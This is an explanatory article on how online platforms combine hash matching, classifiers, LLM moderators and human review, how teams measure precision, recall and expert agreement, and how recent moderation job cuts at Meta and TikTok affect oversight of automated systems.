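# How trust and safety teams audit and oversee automated content moderation

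## How automated moderation makes a decision, and what trust and safety teams do

Trust and safety is the part of an online service that writes its rules against harmful content and conduct, enforces them, and checks the enforcement. The auction site eBay used the phrase in a 1999 press release to describe a programme that offered escrow and customer support to people buying from strangers. Social networks, dating sites and app stores later adopted it, and the work expanded beyond fraud to harassment, hate speech, child abuse imagery and violent extremism. The basic unit of this work is the moderation decision, a choice to remove, restrict, label or leave up a piece of content, or to restrict an account.

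Software now makes many moderation decisions. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine learning in moderation to about 2016. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs automated checks on what people post and sends human reviewers the cases those checks cannot settle.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a slur in the caption. Services order their checks differently, and small ones skip several, but on a large service the post might go through the following steps.

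Software first compares the photograph with material the service has already ruled on. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and searches a database for the same or a very similar one. Services use this method to find known child abuse imagery and terrorist material, and it also works well for a meme that thousands of people repost. It works poorly when small differences matter. Meta (2022) illustrated the problem with three pictures: a misleading headline about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words made the headline true. Loose matching removes the true headline as well as the misleading one, but strict matching misses the screenshot.

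The photograph in the example matches nothing, so the post goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score from 0 to 1 how likely content is to break a given rule. The hate speech classifier gives this post 0.93.

At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the model's prediction to decide whether to delete a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a reviewer. The system relies on thresholds, the scores above which it acts or calls in a person. In an example from the training material of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a membership body for people in this work, the system automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. With those settings, the post that scored 0.93 would go to a reviewer. At 0.995 it would have been removed automatically, and at 0.6 it would have stayed up without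 review. Teams set the thresholds according to how many wrongful removals they will tolerate and how many cases their reviewers can handle.

In newer systems, the second look often comes from an LLM moderator. This is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, that is given a rule and a piece of content and judges whether the content breaks the rule. The written rule and instructions are its policy prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes a template from their work at Meta. The template supplies the post and the account's username, bio, stated country, follower count and some recent content. It then sets out the policy as numbered steps and calls for reasoning followed by an answer on each step.

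The answer also has a probability, and the team can apply a threshold to it as before. However, Liu and colleagues found that these probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, because the model has usually reached its conclusion in the reasoning before it produces the answer. Moving the threshold therefore changes few decisions. One of their remedies was to run the model several times on the same post and combine the results.

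The main reason not to give every post to an LLM is cost. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), which describes a system for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, rules that out as prohibitively expensive. In its system, a cheaper model discards the low-risk videos and the LLM examines only the rest. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same selective use, with LLMs reserved for grey areas such as sarcasm and cultural nuance. If the cheaper model wrongly discards a violation as low-risk, the LLM never sees it and the whole system misses it.

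An LLM moderator can also work in the user's favour. Meta uses LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it is confident that the posts break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

The post with the slur is harder to judge, because one person may use such a word as an attack and another may reclaim it with pride. Meta's *How review teams work* uses this example to explain why some cases need people. The post therefore joins a human review queue. Software routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and ranks it against the rest of the queue. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) lists three of the ranking factors: how fast the content is spreading, how severe the harm would be, and how likely a violation is. The reviewer can look at surrounding material such as comments, and can pass a hard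 case to policy specialists.

If the reviewer decides that the post is an attack and the service removes it, the service must tell the user in the European Union. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, the notice must explain the action and the reasons for it, identify the facts behind it and disclose any use of automated decision-making. Article 20 gives users the right to complain through the platform's own system about removals, reduced visibility, stopped payments and suspended accounts. TSPA notes that companies rely less on automation at this stage because an automated safety net is more likely to miss significant problems.

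### What staff can change, and how fast

A trained classifier and an LLM moderator may give the same verdict on the same post, but they store the rule in different places, so a trust and safety team has different options when the rule changes.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the rule itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a policy, and training then infers a boundary from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. If the team decides to permit reclaimed slurs, it has to find examples, label them under the new rule and retrain the model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), written at Spotify, adds that relabelling the old data after a revision is often impractical.

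Liu and colleagues report that getting a few thousand good new labels at Meta usually takes several months. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of correction adds several weeks. In the meantime, staff can change the classifier's threshold immediately, but this only makes it stricter or more lenient across the board and can't add a distinction that was missing from the training data.

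When the moderator is an LLM, staff edit the policy prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) claimed that this cuts the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. In the method it describes, policy experts label a small set of cases with carefully agreed answers, which practitioners call a golden set. The model labels the same cases without seeing the answers, and the experts study the disagreements and rewrite any ambiguous wording in the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

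The "hours" figure comes from the company that sells the model, and Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. They argue that changing a sentence is quick, but that drafting, evaluation and trials determine how long a rule change takes. That seems right, because the effect of an edit is hard to predict. Palla and colleagues report that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing punctuation, can alter a model's outputs. *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise warns that concerns about wording apply even to posts that have not changed.

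A small revision to a prompt, meant for one kind of post, can change the decision on another. Labelled data gives some protection against this kind of error because thousands of examples average out one labeller's mistake, but a prompt has no similar protection. Neumann and colleagues point out that the model's developer has usually also set its own instructions, which take priority over the team's prompt.

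Detail in the prompt does help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky. With only short definitions of each category, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the flagging. But this result may not carry over to a longer policy such as Meta's, which has more than 26,000 words to Bluesky's 3,000 or so. Palla and colleagues cite research in which models did worse as their input grew longer.

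Classifiers are still useful. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading model, and the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines.

### The older division of labour

Before LLM moderators, companies split this work between groups that had fairly little to do with one another. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* describes the standard pattern, in which content policy staff write the rules and operations staff run day-to-day moderation, including training, quality assurance and managing any outside contractor that supplies reviewers. Engineers build the classifiers and review tools, and data scientists measure how much rule-breaking there is.

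Facebook in 2018 is the largest example of this pattern. Silver (2018), the company's vice-president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* that it had 7,500 content reviewers, made up of employees, contractors and staff of partner companies. By December, Facebook had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, about half of whom reviewed content. New reviewers trained with a live instructor for at least 80 hours, then practised on a replica of the real system. After that, they worked through a queue of reported posts one at a time.

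Quality checkers re-examined a sample of the reviewers' decisions every week, and Facebook audited the checkers too. Silver wrote that, in theory, two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision, and she blamed differences in judgement on policies that were not prescriptive enough. She gave no figure for how often reviewers were wrong.

The reviewers' decisions were also used as training data. Meta described its technology as learning from thousands of human decisions, so if reviewers misread a rule, the classifier could learn the same mistake. Policy experts were best placed to notice such a mistake but could not easily fix it. Palla and colleagues describe policy experts writing guidelines that machine-learning teams then turned into labelled datasets, often with limited collaboration between the two groups.

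### Two kinds of error

A moderation system can act against content that breaks no rule, which is called a wrongful removal or false positive, or leave up content that does break one, which is called a missed violation or false negative. Human reviewers make both kinds of mistake, but software can repeat one very quickly. In March 2021, according to TSPA, Twitter users discovered a bug that suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis".

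Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule. The system removes 9,000 posts, of which 8,100 are violations.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Left up | 1,900 | 989,100 | 991,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the system's removals that were right, which here is 8,100 out of 9,000, or 90%. The other 900 are wrongful removals. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the system removed, which here is 8,100 out of 10,000, or 81%. The system missed the other 1,900 violations.

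Prevalence is the share of content that breaks a rule. In this example, it is 1% of all posts and about 0.19% of the posts still up after the removals. A service can also measure prevalence by views, so that a missed post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so to interpret a prevalence figure, readers need to know whether it counts posts or views.

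Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. The system in the example scores 99.7%, but a system that removed nothing would score 99%, because only 1% of posts break the rule.

The choice of denominator matters just as much with real figures. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large-scale spam, which is a precision of 80 to 90%. For the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and also that it had removed less than 0.1% of content in error. These figures are compatible because precision is a share of removals, while the 0.1% is a share of all content. In the invented example, too, one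 removal in ten is wrong, and the 900 wrongful removals are 0.09% of all posts.

A system with high precision can also have very low recall. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them to be violations. They found that Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on those posts, so everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed 88% of violations. The best of the models they tested had a recall of 0.67 but a precision of 0.55, so almost half of what it flagged broke no rule. They consider this a large improvement, based on a score that combines the two measures, but users whose harmless posts were removed might disagree.

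Those recall figures are based on about 27 violations, so finding or missing a single one changes recall by nearly four percentage points. The researchers had to read a thousand posts, nearly all harmless, to find that many violations.

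## How the work moved from judging posts to overseeing systems

Majumdar and colleagues read their thousand Bluesky posts to measure a moderation system, and had no say in whether any of the posts stayed up. Trust and safety teams have long done some similar checking, such as the weekly checks on Facebook's reviewers in 2018, but most of the people doing moderation work decided on posts one at a time. Software now makes many of those decisions. The headline percentages make it hard to tell how many, and it is even harder to find out what happened to the people who used to make them.

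### From classifiers to LLM moderators

Classifiers came first, and Bernard dates their arrival to about 2016. Meta began in 2017 with a system that filtered violent extremist content, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting.

Many posts never reached a human reviewer. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) explained that Meta used severity and likely spread to decide which posts would go without human review, and that it declined to say how many user reports no moderator saw. This complicates comparisons with later LLM systems, because some of their decisions replace a person's, while others may concern posts that would otherwise have received no decision.

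Meta also cut 11,000 jobs across the company in November 2022, 13% of its staff, and announced 10,000 more cuts in March 2023. LLM moderators can hardly explain those losses, because OpenAI published its method for moderating with GPT-4 only later that year.

By 2025 the large platforms were making serious use of LLMs. Meta announced in January that the models would give a "second opinion" on some content. In August, TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Bernard cites.

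On 19 March 2026, Meta went further, announcing that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers and says the new tools are built on large language models.

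Meta gave two examples of work it considered better suited to technology: repetitive review of graphic content, which can harm the people who do it, and enforcement against drug sellers and scammers, who constantly change their tactics. Meta is therefore giving machines some hard cases as well as routine ones. It reserved some decisions for people because of their consequences, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

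Three months later, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same report, puts the target above 90% and dates the replacement of half the review requests to 2025.

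### What the automation figures count

The Financial Times figure is a share of the cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a person. Classifiers had already handled a lot of content before it could reach that queue, so the figure measures how much of the remaining human work LLMs took over. It also counts cases rather than hours, so if the LLMs took the quickest cases first, the reviewers' workload fell by less than half. And since Meta uses LLMs to clear harmless posts out of the queue, some of the reviews the LLMs replaced would have led to no action.

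PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of the DSA Transparency Database, a public record run by the European Commission, where online platforms submit their reasons for restricting content. In that analysis, software made 97% of detections of potentially violating content across major platforms, and platforms made more than half of all removal decisions fully automatically. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because PwC does not identify the analysis, the platforms or the period, and the records are the platforms' own descriptions of what they did.

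It still helps to distinguish detection, which means finding a post that might break a rule, from decision, which means choosing what happens to it. A classifier detected the post that contained a slur, and a reviewer decided what to do with it. If a user had reported the post and an LLM had then removed it, a person would have detected it and software would have made the decision.

If PwC's shares held for the 9,000 removals in the running example, software would have found 8,730 of the posts and removed at least 4,500 with nobody involved. A person would have taken some part in the rest, at most 4,500 removals. A reader who mistook the 97% for the share of decisions made by software would think people took part in only 270.

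This mistake is easy to make because the same number appears elsewhere with other meanings. According to Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, TikTok said that automated systems had detected and deleted about 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. That figure covers removal as well as detection, and it appears to describe far more automation than the "more than half" in PwC's report. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university's newsletter on misinformation, gives a third 97% figure, the share of violent and graphic posts removed by Meta in the second quarter of 2025 that the company caught before they reached users. RMIT adds that AI systems "likely" caught them, so the figure doesn't establish who or what made the decision.

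All of these figures also leave out the posts that stay up. A database of restrictions would contain none of the 991,000 posts that the system in the running example left up. On a large service, human moderators see only a small fraction of such posts. Since leaving a post up is also a moderation decision, software was probably making nearly all moderation decisions well before the first LLM moderator. The change in 2025 and 2026 was in how services handled the remaining cases, which the older systems had passed to people.

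### Job cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok's cuts are easier to link to moderation than Meta's, because the company announced them as changes to its trust and safety division. More than 400 trust and safety staff left its London offices in 2025, Moise reports. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned at the time that the cuts could weaken TikTok's ability to protect users.

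Dublin followed on 1 July 2026. TikTok employed more than 2,000 people in Ireland and expected a net loss of about 300 jobs, according to Biçer's *TikTok could cut around 300 jobs in Ireland* (2026). By mid-August the company was offering redundancy agreements, and The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the number of new posts at 320. A month later, TikTok told its Dublin staff about plans for more lay-offs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026). RMIT also mentions several rounds of cuts to the moderation team in Singapore.

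TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language rather than by region, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. The loss of a team in Dublin can therefore affect users anywhere who post in that team's language.

At Meta, the change initially affects contractors whose agreements the company does not renew, according to heise online, so the first people to lose work were mostly employed by other companies. RMIT reports that more than a thousand people in Dublin had jobs at risk by July 2026, including 720 at a firm that supplied content moderation and AI training. In February, Meta had ended a large contract in Kenya, which left more than 1,000 annotators without work. Annotators label data to train AI models and do not rule on users' posts, so their losses should not be counted as lost moderation jobs, although the two groups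 often work under similar conditions.

The figures for Meta's own employees cover the whole company. According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters reported a week before the March announcement that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its workforce, which a company spokesperson dismissed as speculative. In the spring, Meta announced a cut of about 10%, or some 8,000 people, and it moved thousands of others to new AI departments. It is unclear how many people in either group had worked in trust and safety.

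It is also unclear how many of the lost jobs were replaced by software. Meta plans to use fewer vendors and strengthen its internal workforce, but RMIT notes that TikTok's plan for Dublin may send more work to outside firms through "business partnerships". Some of the jobs TikTok cuts may therefore go to contractors rather than software.

Saving money is another disputed explanation. Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta was automating mainly to help pay for its AI investments and would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and cited better results in its own tests. PwC, which is otherwise enthusiastic about automation, cautions that running AI at scale does not automatically cost less than employing human reviewers. Meta's savings are an expectation reported by insiders, and no published account would let anyone check them.

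### Whether reviewers move into oversight

Both companies present the change as a move towards more skilled work. TikTok said it would shift resources from "legacy frontline tasks" to "higher-skilled, judgement-based, and specialized positions". Meta said that experts would "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" its AI systems. PwC, which advises companies on this sort of reorganisation, argues more generally that companies can move staff and budgets from high-volume review to difficult cases, appeals and checks on the models. It gives no example of a company that has done so, and it calls its own account of the change a hypothesis.

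In Dublin, a net loss of about 300 jobs alongside 320 new posts implies that TikTok planned to abolish about 620 posts. Even if displaced staff filled every new post, nearly half of those affected would not get one. The true share is probably higher, because outside candidates can apply for specialist jobs. TikTok also did not say that all of the new jobs involve overseeing automated systems. These figures predate the lay-offs announced in September.

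Displaced reviewers may not qualify for the new work either. PwC lists pharmacologists, lawyers and financial compliance professionals among the specialists that companies will need. RMIT, citing the Economist, observes that advertisements for annotators with doctorates have become fairly common. Somebody who has spent years reviewing videos knows a great deal about where the rules fail, but is unlikely to have these qualifications.

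Reviewers at Meta's vendors face a more basic obstacle because they don't work for Meta. When it ends a vendor's contract, they can't transfer internally, so Meta would have to hire them. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to strengthen a specialised team with deep expertise in applying its rules, but doesn't give the team's current or planned size or say how many former reviewers it will take on. Facebook had roughly 15,000 content reviewers at the end of 2018, so the team could grow considerably and still absorb only a small fraction of a workforce that size.

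Eight months after Meta made that promise, several of its employees gave the Guardian a very different account. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aisha Down's report of 25 November, in which one employee described moderation at Meta as operating with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Știrile ProTV adds that the same employee had repeatedly tried to raise a problem with a particular team and discovered that the whole team was gone.

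Meta had said that it would need less outside help with review, so cuts among reviewers would not by themselves contradict its plans. But according to Știrile ProTV, an employee said that Meta was letting go of both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled more complex cases. Cutting the full-time staff would be harder to reconcile with Meta's statements, because they already did the kind of work it had promised to keep for people. They would also have been obvious candidates to evaluate its AI systems.

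This testimony comes from a handful of anonymous employees of a very large company. The reductions of half or two-thirds applied to some teams, and the employees might not know about a new evaluation group elsewhere in the business. However, the spokesperson's reply, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), defended the accuracy of the new systems and the fairness of enforcement but did not mention staffing. Infobae notes that nobody outside Meta has verified the test results behind that defence.

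Neither the companies' statements nor the press coverage of the cuts includes figures for how many people worked on review, appeals and evaluation before and after the cuts, or how many moved from one to another. Those figures would largely settle whether oversight jobs are replacing review jobs. Without them, the claim rests on what the companies say they intend.

The new work may also need fewer people. When people judge posts individually, ten times as many posts require about ten times as many reviewers. If they instead check a random sample of a system's decisions, the sample size depends mainly on how precise an estimate the team wants, and hardly at all on how many posts the service handles. Appeals and difficult cases still increase with volume, so how many jobs remain depends largely on how many of those a company still sends to a person.

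Some Meta employees doubt that the remaining staff can oversee the systems properly. Several told the Financial Times that the company was introducing LLMs too quickly and without adequate measures of their performance, which Meta disputes. The Guardian's sources described a mixture of LLMs and older algorithms, with thousands of constantly changing parameters, which even employees found hard to understand. If these accounts are right, Meta has taken people out of individual decisions faster than it has equipped them to check the whole system.

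The leaders of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, asked for such checks within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They called for regular audits of the systems' actual performance, published test results and independent oversight. They also offered the board's services for that oversight, so they have an institutional interest in the recommendation.

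Oversight work can also be automated, so a reviewer who moved from judging posts to judging product changes could find that software had taken over much of the new job too. Before Meta launches a new feature, it assesses whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Until recently, people carried out almost all of these assessments. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of them, including those for changes to algorithms and safety features.

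## Setting the standard of a correct decision

In the running example, 900 of the 9,000 removals were wrong. We know this only because the example is invented. At a real company, someone has to read each post and decide whether it broke the rule, and a colleague may disagree. The team has to decide whose judgment will count as correct before it can audit anything.

Teams define correct decisions with a reference set, or golden set, of examples with agreed answers, and test both people and software against it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks the people and systems that could supply those answers. The people who wrote the policy come first, followed by highly trained specialists, then experienced reviewers who supervise others, and finally the large human teams and models that do most of the labelling. At Pinterest, the specialists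 label the golden set, which stays small because their time is expensive.

### How a team builds a reference set

The team first has to turn the policy into questions that a reader can answer from the case. For the post with a slur, these might be whether the word is on the list of slurs, whether it is aimed at somebody, and whether the writer is using it about themselves. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote each policy as a definition, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They left out criteria that would require readers to check whether a claim was true or guess what its author intended. They considered a policy clear if people could apply it separately and reach the same conclusions.

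Some rules can't pass that test because the answer depends on facts outside the post. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), annotators flagged a case for adjudication if they would have had to make assumptions about the user's history, identity or intent. A company can give its experts more context, such as the user's bio and recent posts, but it should check whether the system had the same information. If the system had only the caption, its mistake may be due to missing context rather than a misreading of the rule.

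The next step is to choose the cases. A random sample contains very few violations, so Tian and colleagues also take candidates from user reports, and use a model to pick those least like the cases already in the set. Their set for adult content has a good balance of violations and harmless material. This balance makes it useful for testing whether a system applies the rule correctly, but it also makes the error rate on the set a misleading estimate of the error rate in normal use.

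The system in the running example removes 81% of violations and about 0.09% of harmless posts. On a set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 ordinary harmless posts, it would remove 810 violations and about one harmless post, so its precision would be 99.9% instead of 90%. If the harmless posts were all difficult borderline cases, its precision might be far below 90%.

Two or more experts then label each case without seeing one another's answers or the system's. Majumdar and colleagues began with a pilot of 100 Bluesky posts, which two annotators labelled separately. The pair reviewed their disagreements and wrote a codebook with rules for cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then labelled all 4,000 posts in the study, and a third annotator settled the remaining disagreements.

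On the 1,000 random posts, the two annotators initially disagreed about 31, more than the roughly 27 that were finally classed as violations. The recall figures from that sample therefore depend partly on how the annotators resolved those disagreements. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, they disagreed about 163. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

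*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar process for grading the answers of AI models. Most of the experts who label the cases did not write the standard, which seems wise, because the people who wrote it know what they meant even when the text is unclear. A senior expert adjudicates disagreements, and some go to a larger group. When experts keep disagreeing on one point, the team also revisits the wording of the rule.

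The team should record the original labels and the reason for the final answer. Otherwise, someone who finds an odd answer a year later can't tell whether it was a mistake or a deliberate reading of the policy. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on telephone speech, three of 197 human labels turned out to be wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes how auditors can check moderation data for such errors. They see the image, the policy and the agreed answer, and mark the answer if it seems wrong or ambiguous.

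The reference set must also stay out of the training data, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them. Chakrabarti and colleagues held back some policies from training as well as some posts. Repeatedly editing a prompt against the same golden set, as Pinterest's engineers do, creates a less obvious version of this problem, because they may settle on wording that suits those cases but does worse on others. Testing the prompt on a second set that nobody consults during editing would show whether this has happened.

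Finally, the set needs new cases as content changes and new labels as the policy changes. Pinterest ties each version of the set to a version of the policy. When the policy changes, specialists relabel the existing cases under the new rule, so the team knows which decisions should change before it alters any prompt or retrains any reviewer.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two experts label 100 posts with these results:

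| | Expert B: violation | Expert B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: violation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Expert A: no violation | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each expert calls 20% of the posts violations. If they did so at random, both would say "violation" on 4% of posts (0.2 × 0.2) and "no violation" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

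kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose the experts both said "violation" on only one post, both said "no violation" on 89, and again disagreed on 10, with each calling 5 of them violations. They would still agree on 90% of posts. But chance agreement would rise to about 89%, and kappa would fall to 0.11.

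*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that break rules, reports that a committee of LLMs matched the human answers on 24 of 30 records, or 80%. But kappa was only 0.14, because the committee found just one of the five violations.

Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since reviewers who learned the same misreading of the policy will agree. On Pinterest's golden set, the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. Voting can correct one reviewer's slip but not a mistake that all three make.

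### Why disagreement limits what a test can show

Suppose two experts review 100 posts and agree on 90. Two automated systems match the experts on those 90, but on the other ten, one system always agrees with expert A and the other with expert B. If the team uses A's answers as the standard, the first system scores 100% and the second 90%. If it uses B's answers, the scores are reversed. A gap of up to ten points can therefore come entirely from the choice of expert. Adjudication produces one official answer per post, but a different adjudicator's answers might have changed which system scored higher.

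*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) formalizes this limit. If the correct answer is whatever a randomly chosen annotator would say, a system does best by giving the most common answer to each item. With these two experts, it would be right on the 90 posts they agreed on and, on average, half of the other ten, so no system's expected score could exceed 95%.

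The choice of expert has also changed the ranking of real models. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), three experts labelled 102 items chosen for being close to the line between divisive content and hate. Kappa between pairs of experts was 0.37 to 0.50. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of about 0.71 with one expert but 0.36 and 0.48 with the others, whose closest matches were different models. Services most need help with borderline posts like these, though ordinary posts would produce far less disagreement.

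Disagreement doesn't always explain a poor score, though. In *TamilEOT*, label errors limited the highest achievable score to roughly 97%, but the best model reached 86%, so label errors can't account for most of its mistakes.

A fairer test compares how often a system agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for an LLM that checked other models' responses for rule violations. The LLM's kappa with the human annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.76. That is a good result, although the human comparison covered only 90 responses, and similar kappas don't mean that the LLM and the people made the same kinds of mistake.

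According to The Decoder, Meta says the language models in its new moderation systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who set the correct answers and how often they agreed. If reviewers were wrong on ten posts in every 100, a 13% reduction would mean 1.3 fewer errors, but the two experts above disagreed about ten in every 100.

### Cases on which reasonable experts differ

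Moderators often disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers enforce the rules with help from bots. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that different moderators had taken opposing actions on it. Almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot, typically because a person restored a comment the bot had removed. Language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones.

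Many of these communities were political, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. A case also appears as undisputed in the logs when only one moderator looked at it, so the logs can't show how often two moderators would have disagreed if both had judged every comment independently.

The simplest response is to take a majority vote, which is reasonable when the minority made a mistake. But with reclaimed slurs, the minority may be the people who understand how a community uses the word. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, and found that three later interventions failed to restore accuracy on the contested posts. It concludes that the labelling itself needs better representation. Adding one person from each affected group wouldn't settle the matter, because members of the same community also differ over reclaimed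 language, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues.

Another option is to let experts answer "uncertain". *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) let five annotators do so, then compared their majority answers with the dataset's labels, leaving out any example where "uncertain" won the vote. This avoids inventing an answer, but the resulting score covers only the clearer cases.

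*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a better solution, which it tests on German moderation data. It marks the model right or wrong on cases where people agree, and scores disputed cases by how closely the model's probabilities match the spread of human opinion.

A platform still has to decide whether each disputed post stays up. The policy's owner can choose an official answer for consistency, but the reference set should keep the experts' individual labels and mark the case as disputed. The team can then report those cases separately and check whether the system passes them to a person. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests ways to choose posts for human review automatically, using disagreement between AI agents to predict which ones human annotators would dispute.

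### When the standard moves

A change in the standard can look like a change in what users see. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta said the figure "appeared to increase" because the company had improved reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. According to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*, Meta had given the same explanation a quarter earlier for increases in several categories.

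That explanation is plausible, because very small changes in labelling can have this effect. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula:

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations the labellers catch, and f is the share of harmless material they wrongly label as violating.

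Suppose that true prevalence on Instagram was 0.108% throughout. If better training raised the share of violations that reviewers caught from 60% to 92%, measured prevalence would rise from about 0.065% to 0.10%, which is closer to the truth. But if true prevalence was 0.065% throughout, the same rise would occur if reviewers who had previously made no mistakes began wrongly labelling 35 of every 100,000 harmless views as violations, and the new figure would be less accurate than the old one.

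Meta's reference to improved training suggests the first explanation. To check it, the company could ask reviewers with the new training to relabel a sample from the earlier period, much as Pinterest relabels its golden set after a policy change. Meta published no such comparison with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from labelling and how much from the content. Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, which will change the standard again.

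When an alert signals a rise, Pinterest checks whether it is real by rerunning the labelling on the same sample and sending the violations that most affect the result to experts. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

### Training on past reviewers' decisions

The Decoder reports that Meta also trains its new language models on past reviewers' decisions, so they can learn the reviewers' mistakes, as the older classifiers could.

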